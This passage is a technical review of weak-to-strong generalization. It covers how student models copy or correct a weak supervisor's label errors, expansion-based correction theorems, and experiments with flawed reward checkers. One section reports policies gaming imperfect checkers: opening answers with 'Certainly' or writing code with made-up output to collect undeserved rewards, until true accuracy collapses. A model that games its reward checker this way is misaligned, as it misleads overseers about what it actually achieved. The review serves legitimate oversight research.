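A student that can represent both the bird and the background learns exactly this function, so it reproduces the whole average error, e(h − b). In the minority, its output is (1 − 2e)b, which has the correct sign only if e is below one half, the same threshold as in the count of exceptions.

A student that can represent only the bird learns (1 − 0.2e)b instead. It filters out 90% of the average error, and the rest shrinks its output slightly without changing the sign. It would learn the species even from labeller B, which gets every minority photograph wrong. An extra feature can therefore harm the student by letting it copy the supervisor's errors.

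A student can have a lower squared error than another and still name the wrong species more often. If 30% of all labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.4b, and the student's inherited error has an average square of 0.36. That student still names every bird correctly. If the labeller is instead wrong on 60% of the minority, the average square is only 0.144 for a student that sees both features, but that student gets the whole minority wrong.

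Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) introduced the projection argument in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that the student can represent the correct function, so that A = 0, and that it can also represent any mixture of two functions it can represent. They prove that the student's error is then at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the weak labels. Of the functions the student can represent, it learns the one closest to the supervisor's, so moving from there towards the correct function cannot bring it closer to the supervisor's. The lines from the student's function to the correct function and to the supervisor's therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the squared distances obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the bound.

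Charikar and colleagues found in experiments on synthetic and real data that the student's gain closely matched the misfit. This is useful because the misfit can be measured without correct labels. But if the student cannot represent the correct function, the misfit also includes correct information that the student failed to learn. Charikar and colleagues add error terms to the bound to allow for a small shortfall of this kind and for limited data. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

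Li and Cai (2026) give an example in *Accuracy Is Not Value* where the size of the supervisor's error does not determine whether the student improves on the supervisor. They compare two cases, each averaged over two supervisors. In both, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A student trained on correct labels would have an error of A = 2.

| | Inherited | Filtered | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
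|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large error outside what the student can represent | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Large error inside it | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The first student does better than its supervisors and the second does worse. Knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate is not enough to predict which will happen, because Li and Cai proved that the same correlations can occur with either a gain or a loss. Telling the two cases apart generally requires some correct labels, because unlabelled data can look the same in both. In a simulation Li and Cai built with many supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice. Their theory covers squared loss and linear students, so it applies to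 full fine-tuning of a large model only as an approximation.

### When students correct systematic errors

The split into inherited and filtered parts is exact only for a student that projects. Many training methods also shrink the student's outputs, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping early. This shrinkage introduces new errors, which the supervisor's errors can partly cancel. In a minimal example from Li and Cai, the correct value is 1 and the student learns half of its label's value. It therefore learns 0.5 from a correct label, but learns the correct value from a supervisor's label of 2.

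*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less contrived case of students correcting systematic errors. The supervisor and student are both random-feature models, which compute fixed random functions of the input and train only the weights that combine them. They are trained with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The supervisor trains on examples with true but possibly noisy labels, and the student trains on new inputs that the supervisor labels.

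The supervisor's error has two parts: variance, which comes from noise in its training labels, and bias, which would remain even without that noise. Wu and colleagues studied how fast the student's and supervisor's errors fall as the supervisor's training set grows. If variance dominates the supervisor's error, the error of a student with a suitable size and penalty can always fall faster. For a broad range of tasks, the student can reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error does not fall at all.

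Bias is harder for a student to correct than random error, because the supervisor repeats it on every new batch of inputs. But students don't always inherit a systematic error. Here too, some achieve a faster rate than their supervisor, even when the supervisor trained on clean labels, as two of the three students did in a simulation.

The result for bias depends on several conditions:

- The supervisor must be badly tuned. No student improves on the rate of an optimally tuned one.
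- The student must have more random features than the supervisor, with its sample size and penalty in a suitable range.
- The correct function must be fairly smooth, and both its components and those of the features must shrink at a regular rate (a power law).
- Both models must draw their inputs from the same distribution.

The improvement in bias also disappears when the student has unlimited weakly labelled data, or when both models have unlimited features. In those cases, only variance can improve.

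When students reduce bias, most of that bias comes from the supervisor having too few random features, and the student draws a different set. Errors caused by a misleading background are different because a strong pretrained student can usually detect the background as well as the supervisor can. Wu and colleagues' model has no minority group, and they measure only average squared error, so their result does not show that a student would correct these errors. However, in experiments with real pretrained models, Liu and colleagues found that on all four of their datasets, students outperformed supervisors that had learned a spurious correlation, as long as the student's data had the original share of minority examples.

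## What happens when the error rate is fixed and only the pattern changes?

The arguments so far imply that two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different students. One way to test this is to keep the number of wrong labels constant and change only where they fall. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023, in three experiments alongside their main results. Researchers have since run similar tests on other tasks, and on training that replaces labels with a program that checks answers.

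### A supervisor that sees part of what the student sees

The first experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions that Burns and colleagues had converted into a two-class task. They fed the questions to a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. They then trained simple linear classifiers on these numbers, leaving the language model unchanged. The weak supervisors used only the first numbers in each list, while the students used those and more. This design allowed a student to reproduce its supervisor exactly, including every error, by giving the additional numbers a weight of zero.

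The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions, then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The split into inherited and filtered error predicts roughly this, because a student that can represent all of its supervisor's error filters none of it out.

On test questions, the students also agreed with their supervisors substantially more often than the supervisors were right. With two classes, this tells us something about the students' mistakes. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and c the share of questions that both get wrong. Both are right on w + s − 1 + c of the questions, so they agree on

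w + s − 1 + 2c.

This exceeds w only if c is more than half of 1 − s, the student's error rate. So the supervisor had also made most of the student's mistakes. If two classifiers with 80% accuracy erred independently, they would share only a fifth of their mistakes.

A student that makes the same mistakes as its supervisor need not have copied them, because some questions may mislead both. For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. The features and the label accuracy were the same as before, so the pattern of errors explains the difference.

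They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping various shares of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. A student that used all the numbers recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. The random flips averaged out, but the student learned the supervisor's answer rather than the correct one, because the supervisor's answer was now the more common label on similar questions.

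Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and 20% of its labels are flipped at random. The new labels are 68% accurate, because 64% were right and stayed right, and 4% were wrong and became right. A student that recovers the supervisor's answers gains 12 points over its labels. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR is 0.55, although it has corrected none of the supervisor's own mistakes. Human labels probably contain both careless slips and shared misconceptions, so a student could improve on them considerably and still reproduce all the misconceptions.

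### Six ways to place the same number of errors

For the second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models. They made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the error rate of the same small model. One set was the small model's own labels. For the other five, they started from the correct labels and flipped those of

- random examples,
- the longest prompts,
- the shortest prompts,
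- the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or
- the examples that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

The students' PGR and the course of their training both varied widely between these patterns. Students trained with random flips often kept improving throughout. With the small model's own errors, they often improved at first and then began to reproduce the errors. They learned to reproduce errors much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts.

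The limit of one half from the previous section explains why prompt length makes such a difference. Suppose the labels on the longest fifth of prompts are all wrong and the rest are right. The student can recognise these prompts by their length, and the error rate among them is 100%. A rule that gives the wrong answer to the longest prompts and the right answer to shorter ones fits every label. If the same number of labels are flipped at random instead, the error rate is 20% in every group that the student can recognise.

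The small model's errors lie between these two cases. They follow some rule, but it takes longer to learn. To estimate the harm from learning it, Burns and colleagues checked each student against correct labels during training. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. For reward modelling, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 0.05. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on that task often began to fall before it had seen all the training data once. It had not yet had a chance to memorise repeated examples, so it was learning the supervisor's errors from new ones.

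Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a classifier of about 395 million parameters that sorts messages into several classes, for example by choosing the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled, and tested it on 1,065 others. With the original labels, it was 86.9% accurate. They then replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and by 7.4 points when each was the label that the classifier most often confuses with the right one.

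These errors depend on the correct class, as in a transition matrix, and no class came close to having more wrong labels than right ones. Rolnick and colleagues had found that such errors made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. The amount of data may explain the disagreement, since the sorting task had only about 78 training examples per answer. Random errors also did more harm on that task when data were scarcer. With half the training set, the same 20% error rate lowered the score by 5.6 points. On a question with twelve options, 20% random errors leave the correct label 78 percentage points ahead of the most common wrong one, but paired errors at the same rate leave it only 60 points ahead.

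Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once, and they didn't test whether paired errors do more harm because the wrong option is easily confused with the right one or only because it is always the same. They also chose the pairs from the classifier's mistakes on the test set, which may exaggerate the difference. A much simpler classifier, based on word and letter counts, lost 6.9 points to random errors and 10.1 to paired ones, so at least the ordering doesn't depend on the network. At a 40% error rate, it lost 19.5 points to random errors and 35.1 to paired ones.

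Realistic errors can do more damage than random ones, even when they are much closer to the correct answer. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small network to add numbers, then had it train on its own answers to gradually longer sums. Its natural mistakes were mostly single digits off by one, or missing digits near the end of the answer. The researchers added artificial errors to the training answers. Some were random numbers of the right length, and others imitated the natural mistakes by changing or dropping a few of the last digits. After five more rounds of training, the imitations had done more harm than the random numbers. An answer with one wrong digit is mostly correct, but it also fits a slightly wrong way of adding, whereas a random number fits no method.

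### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

In their third experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the same errors but made them easier to copy. They added the weak label to every prompt in a short remark, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" A student could then match every training label by repeating the answer in the remark.

The average PGR for plain fine-tuning fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers, the average was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. On several individual tasks, though, the student trained with this loss still improved noticeably on its supervisor.

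This comparison is the best controlled of the three, because the supervisor, its mistakes and the student were the same with and without the remark. Neither the number of errors nor their position can therefore explain the fall in PGR. If we count exceptions as before, a rule that repeats the remark has none, whereas the correct rule has one for each of the supervisor's errors. A language model also needs to learn very little to repeat the remark.

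The test is also extreme because it gives the student the supervisor's answer for each example. In practice, the student would have to predict that answer from the question. The experiment therefore shows that perfectly imitable errors can remove nearly all of the gain, but not how predictable ordinary errors must be to do the same.

### Do stronger students copy more errors or fewer?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels. The trend was strongest on the examples that the supervisors had got wrong, and it appeared even without early stopping.

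They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data. But with two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so its rate of agreement with the supervisor's errors is its own error rate on those examples. Larger models have more knowledge and would probably do better on those examples even if they could predict the supervisor's labels as well as smaller models can. The result therefore can't distinguish an inability to copy errors from a tendency to give the correct answer. The experiment with the remark gives the second explanation only limited support, because the students' knowledge no longer helped them much once copying became trivial.

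This trend may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human mistakes more easily. A model that is very good at predicting what people will say might copy these mistakes nearly as easily as it would copy an answer written into the prompt.

There is some evidence for one premise of the warning, that models already carry information about human mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compares the probabilities that language models give to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with how often students choose those options. The correlation generally rose with model size, most clearly for Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and was usually higher in instruction-tuned models. The study did not train the models on the students' answers, so it does not test whether they would adopt the mistakes in weak-to-strong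 training.

Whether the two models err alike also matters when both are language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 tasks. They measured how similar the two models in each pair were by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

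The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would give the same answer to 82% of two-class questions. Across the pairs, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. A student can use what it already knows to correct a supervisor's mistake, unless it would have made the same mistake itself.

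Goel and colleagues also found that popular language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend with another measure, the rate at which two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. That rate was higher for pairs of accurate models and for pairs with the same developer or base architecture.

These findings are compatible with the one about larger students. Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor small and made the student larger, which widened the gap between them. The later comparisons include pairs in which both models are capable. If future supervisors improve along with their students, the gap may stay the same while their mistakes overlap more. Weak-to-strong training could then bring smaller gains even though each supervisor makes fewer errors than the last.

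### When a checker takes the place of labels

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to each problem. The checker gives each accepted answer a reward of 1 and each rejected answer a reward of 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers to a problem receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

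Like supervisors, checkers make mistakes. A test may miss a bug in a program, or a checker may reject "0.5" because it expected "1/2". An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the problem or on other properties of the answer, such as its format or whether it contains a particular word.

Random errors have the same effect here as on labels. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. Correct answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the difference is

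J = 1 − a − b.

As long as J is positive, correct answers still receive a higher reward on average than incorrect ones. If both error rates equal r, J is 1 − 2r, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink the signal in labels.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker exists. They added errors of their own design to that checker, trained two models for 500 steps each, and tested the models on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts. Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of the sums at the sampling setting used in training.

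| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
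| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly slowed training. OLMo3-7B still finished well below its best result in two of these runs, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap. Systematic acceptances did much more harm. With two of the checkers, the policy improved and then plateaued at a mediocre level. With "python" as the trigger, it lost nearly all its initial ability. Repeating the main runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, and so did a 32-billion-parameter model.

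When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, the policy soon learned to produce them, and after about 50 steps the checker accepted almost everything. This caused the plateau, because almost all answers then earned the same reward and the policy had little signal for learning to be more precise.

The two trigger words have different results because they come with different behaviour. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answers with that word and then mostly solved the sum correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" began to write code and made up the output, since it could not run the code. With training, it did this more often and worked out the sum less often.

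Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and its "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it really were. The table shows how the two combine for four of the phrases. Its last column gives the true reward at the end of training, which is about 0.9 with a perfect checker.

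| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases appeared in similarly poor answers, but the policy collapsed only with the more frequent one. It used the rarer phrase too infrequently to learn that the phrase alone earned a reward, and meanwhile it learned to solve the sums without the phrase.

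The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues removed half the range of the checker that accepts nearly correct answers, so that it accepted errors only above the correct value, or only below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training than the original, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided range seems to pull the policy steadily away from the correct value, which is no longer in the middle of the accepted answers.

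It also matters whether the trigger always works. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's performance fell and then partly recovered. At 50%, the policies ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. A correct answer always earns the full reward, so being correct still raises the average reward when the trigger is unreliable, but not when it always works.

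### How much random error can a policy tolerate?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the damage depends more on whether the policy can learn to exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. In one study of random errors, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard set of mathematics problems despite reversed rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.85% without reversed rewards. When rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, where J is zero, the model learned nothing.

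The survey lists several exceptions to this tolerance:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4.
- In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards for up to 15% of questions cost less than 2.
- In a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving far from the original model, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from the absence of a common safeguard that limits the size of each update.

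Accepting wrong answers also lowers scores somewhat more than rejecting correct ones. On a programming task with J = 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, against 20.8 with a perfect checker. J alone therefore does not predict the result even when every error is random.

These results also come from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, entirely random rewards raised the score of a mathematical version of Qwen by 21.4 points on the same set of problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families benefited little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason for Qwen's improvement, but one possibility is that the model had seen many of the problems before training. Qwen models may therefore tolerate wrong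 rewards on that test partly because of what they already knew.

### A policy can look for errors, but a student cannot

A policy's answers determine which rewards it gets. Once a wrong answer with the right trigger earns a reward, training makes such answers more common, which raises the error rate. The rate can go from a few percent to nearly 100% without any change in the checker. False rejections, by contrast, become less common with training. One checker that Egashira and colleagues built rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its correct answers earned rewards again.

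A student that trains on a fixed set of labels can't change how many of them are wrong, and it can't avoid a wrong label by rephrasing its answer. If it copies its supervisor perfectly, it ends up exactly as accurate as the supervisor on similar data. Misleading labels can also make a student less accurate than its supervisor, but their number doesn't grow during training. The collapse from 85.6% to 0.6% is therefore poor evidence of how far weak labels can lower a student's accuracy.

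A checker whose errors depend on the problem is a closer parallel, because the policy does not choose its problems. In the first of two such cases that Gupta and Joshi describe, the tests for certain programming tasks were too lenient. This leniency raised the rewards during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20, and the undeserved rewards did not become more common over 800 steps.

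In the second case, the experimenters replaced reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more answers, by 1.5 points on average when they replaced 10% and 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The policy did not collapse, but the loss is hard to compare with the earlier ones because about a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct. A standard correction for random errors failed even when the experimenters gave it the true error rates. These errors resemble those of a weak supervisor whose mistakes the student would also make, because they stay on the same problems and match the answers the model already tends to give.

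Reward modelling combines the two kinds of training, although Burns and colleagues did not use their students to train a policy. When a student is used that way, it becomes the checker, and any errors it has copied become systematic errors in the reward. A mistake that affects only a few test comparisons could then affect most of what the policy writes, if the policy can learn to trigger it.

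## When can correct labels on the majority repair errors on the minority?

We can call the two species in the bird example ducks, which are usually on water, and sparrows, which are usually on land. Labeller B calls every duck on land a sparrow, but it labels 4,500 ducks on water correctly. A student that learned what a duck looks like from those photographs and applied this on land would correct all 500 errors on ducks.

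The student can fit B's labels without doing so, since the background rule fits all of them. The outcome depends on which photographs the student treats as similar. A theory of label correction by neighbours formalizes this dependence.

### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The neighbourhood of an example x, written N(x), is the set of examples that count as similar to x. For a sentence, it might contain all fluent paraphrases, and for a photograph, all images whose features lie within some distance of the photograph's features. If x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′. The neighbourhood N(U) of a set U contains every neighbour of every member of U.

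The theory divides the data into parts, each with a single correct label. Within a part S, let G be the examples with correct weak labels and W those with wrong ones. The supervisor's error rate in that part is α = P(W | S), and the theory requires it to be below one half.

A student f is robust at x if it gives x and its neighbours the same answer. The share of neighbours that get a different answer is

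r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x)).

The student is fully robust at x if this share is zero, and η-robust if it is at most η.

Expansion means that large sets of correctly labelled examples have many wrongly labelled neighbours. In symbols, it holds with constants c and q if

P(N(U) | W) > c · P(U | G)

for every subset U of G that makes up more than a share q of G. With c = 0.5, for instance, any 80% of the correctly labelled ducks must have neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that some possible student could produce by being right and robust on exactly those examples. That makes the condition weaker, and possible to estimate from a sample.

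### The cost of repeating an error

The argument goes back to self-training, where a student model learns from labels that an earlier model predicted. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) showed why the student need not repeat the errors in those labels.

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 500 of 5,000 ducks. A student that names every duck correctly disagrees with 500 labels. Another student repeats 200 of the errors and corrects the other 300. If it treats neighbours alike, it must also misname the correctly labelled neighbours of those 200 ducks. If there are 600 such neighbours, it disagrees with 300 + 600 = 900 labels. Repeating the errors removes 200 disagreements but adds 600. Training penalises disagreement, so a student that treats neighbours alike is penalised more for repeating a set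 of errors than for correcting it whenever the set has more correctly labelled neighbours than members.

Wei and colleagues measure expansion slightly differently. Their factor c says how many times larger than itself the neighbourhood of any small set within a class must be. They assume that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong and that c exceeds 3. The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the labels and its inconsistency between neighbours. Its error is then at most

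2/(c − 1) × (supervisor's error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ limits the share of examples that a small change can turn into another class. With a supervisor error of 10%, c = 6 and a negligible μ, the student's error is at most 4%.

Expansion is a condition on all the examples that could occur, and a network can benefit from it even when the neighbours in between are not in the training set. For images that a classifier had got wrong, Wei and colleagues searched everything an image generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours much closer than the nearest of 100,000 generated training images.

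### The correction theorem

Lang and colleagues apply the argument in the opposite direction, from correct labels to wrong ones. When the student is right and robust on a correctly labelled example, it gives the same answer for that example's wrongly labelled neighbours. Within a part, that answer is correct for the neighbours too. So if c = 0.5 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled ducks, it corrects at least 45% of the wrong labels.

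Their theorem turns this into a bound on the student's error in the part. It has three conditions:

- The supervisor's error rate α is above zero and below one half.
- Expansion holds with some c and with q below ¾(1 − 2α).
- The examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the part.

Then

err(f, y | S) ≤ err(f, ỹ | S) + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] · P(f not robust | S).

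The student's true error is err(f, y | S), and its rate of disagreement with the weak labels is err(f, ỹ | S). A student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the weak label or where that label is wrong, so its error never exceeds err(f, ỹ | S) + α. Expansion lowers this bound by 1.5cα, and inconsistency between neighbours raises it.

For a fully robust student, the bound is below the supervisor's error when the student disagrees with fewer than 1.5cα of the labels. If α is 10%, c is close to 1 and the student disagrees with 10% of the labels, the bound is about 5%. A sharper version in the same paper gives an error close to zero in this example, so the student disagrees almost exactly where the supervisor is wrong.

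The theorem covers any student that meets its conditions, but it does not show that training will produce one. Full robustness is hard for a neural network to achieve, because tiny changes to an input can often change its answer. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a second version for students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. This version relaxes the condition on the student, but it requires the data to satisfy robust expansion, which means that neighbourhoods must stay large whichever fraction η of the links between neighbours is removed.

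### Labeller A, labeller B and the choice of parts

The condition on α depends on how one divides the data. Labellers A and B each mislabel 10% of the ducks, but A makes errors on both backgrounds and B only on land.

With A's labels, expansion is strong however the photographs are divided, even if only photographs with the same species and background count as neighbours. The wrong labels fall on the same kinds of photographs as the correct ones, so a mislabelled duck on land has about nine correctly labelled neighbours among ducks on land for every mislabelled one.

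Fewer than half the labels in each group must be wrong, the same threshold that applies when errors average out within a group. B's labels fail this requirement if we group by species and background, because every duck on land is labelled wrongly. They meet it if we group by species alone, because 10% of the duck labels are wrong. But the correctly labelled ducks are then the ones on water and the wrongly labelled ducks are the ones on land, so whether the correct labels can repair the errors depends on whether the two sets are neighbours.

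If the student groups photographs by species, every duck on land is a neighbour of ducks on water, and c is close to 1. A consistent student that fits the majority labels then labels the minority correctly. If the student groups photographs by background, no duck on water has a neighbour on land, so c is zero and the theorem gives only the trivial bound. The neighbours of a duck on land are then sparrows on land. Their label, "sparrow", is correct for them but matches the duck's wrong label, so treating neighbours alike reinforces the error.

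Defining neighbours by species, regardless of how the student represents them, doesn't help. Expansion then holds, but a student that classifies by background makes different predictions for ducks on water and ducks on land, so it fails the robustness condition.

The version of the theorem for students that are only mostly consistent allows little inconsistency when the minority is small. Suppose all ducks count as neighbours of one another. A student that copies B still gives each duck on water the same answer as 90% of its neighbours, so it is 0.1-robust on nine tenths of the ducks but wrong about every duck on land. Robust expansion does not hold at η = 0.1, because only a tenth of the links from ducks on water lead to ducks on land, and all of those links could be removed. The student's inconsistency must therefore be smaller than the minority's share of the class, which for a minority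 of 1% means nearly perfect consistency.

### How much more must species count than background?

Most students will use both kinds of similarity. We can model how the two compete as a weighted vote, in which the labels of all the training photographs count toward the label of a new photograph of a duck on land. Other ducks on land have weight 1, ducks on water have weight s, sparrows on land have weight b, and sparrows on water, which share neither the bird nor the background, have weight 0.

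With B's labels, "duck" gets 4,500s votes from the ducks on water. "Sparrow" gets 4,500b votes from the sparrows on land and 500 from the mislabelled ducks. The vote is correct if

s − b > 1/9.

With A's labels, the same count gives s − b > −1/9. A student can therefore learn the species from A's labels even if it weights the background slightly more than the species, whereas B's labels require it to weight the species clearly more. If the labeller labels the majority correctly and mislabels a random share e of the minority, the condition is s − b > (2e − 1)/9. At e = ½, the minority's labels cancel out, so the majority's labels decide the vote.

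By this count, majority labels can correct a minority whose labels are all wrong, and more easily when the minority is small, because there are fewer wrong votes. But the vote treats s and b as fixed. A network that changes its features during training can raise b, and given B's labels, doing so improves the fit. The vote therefore describes a student with frozen features and little flexibility better than it describes one that trains all its weights for a long time.

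### Do pretrained models group images by content or by setting?

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of similarity on DomainNet, a collection of images in styles such as photographs and sketches. They trained classifiers to tell two sets of altered images apart, for example clock photographs and clock sketches. A classifier makes more errors when the two sets are more alike. The table shows the average error in per cent.

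| Input to the classifier | Same class, different style | Same style, different class | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images themselves | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| CLIP features | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| SwAV features | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The raw images are more alike when they share a style than when they share a class. In the features of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, the reverse is true. This favours correction by neighbours and is one reason why a pretrained student might correct errors that a student trained from scratch would copy. SwAV, a contrastive method, learns to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. In its features, images that share a style are about as alike as images that share a class.

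Having images of the same class closer together makes the correct rule easier to find, but a student can still learn a wrong rule based on style if that helps it fit its labels. Even with CLIP features, a classifier can tell two styles of the same class apart more than 95% of the time.

Shen and colleagues studied transfer between styles, with correct labels for one style and none for the other. Ratios of these similarities explained much of the variation in accuracy on the unlabelled style (R² = 0.78). When the researchers chose pretraining images to make the similarities less favourable, accuracy was 4 to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size. This is fairly direct evidence that the pattern of similarity matters, but it concerns missing labels rather than wrong ones.

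*Connect Later* (2024) reports that the similarity condition from this theory fails on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. Contrastive pretraining helped far less there than on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. iWildCam is the closer match to the bird example because photographs from the same camera share a background.

Missing labels turn out to be much easier to repair than wrong ones. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, allow the supervisor to be wrong on every example in a target population, as B is on the minority. Their student has to match the supervisor only on a source population, here the majority, while treating neighbours alike in both. If each target subpopulation connects to a source subpopulation of the same class, the student's error on the target is at most

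max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8ρμ/γ,

where c is again an expansion factor, ρ is the largest ratio of a subpopulation's share in the target to its share in the source, and γ is the lead of the correct label over any other in the source. For B's labels, γ and ρ are both 1. With c of at least 2, the limit is 24μ, so if small changes can turn only 0.1% of photographs into the other species, the student gets at most 2.4% of the minority wrong.

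This bound does not depend on the supervisor's accuracy on the minority, because the student never trains on the supervisor's labels for that group. Leaving those labels out requires knowing which photographs belong to the minority, and ordinary weak-to-strong training does not provide that information. Cai and colleagues tested a related method on images where the subtypes within each class change between source and target. It did more than 8% better than methods that try to make source and target features indistinguishable.

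### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues also checked whether expansion holds on real data, using IMDb film reviews. They used a version of the rule from the first section, which labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often. It labelled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model.

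To produce a neighbour, a language model paraphrased a review without using either word, and GPT-4 then paraphrased the result to include the opposite word. "An incredible burden" could become "a horrible burden", which changes the rule's label but not the sentiment. The table covers the reviews that the rule labelled and gives the worst student error of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
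|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the rule | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly separates the negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, from the positive reviews, where it did not. The earlier argument requires copied errors to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and this condition held only for the negative reviews.

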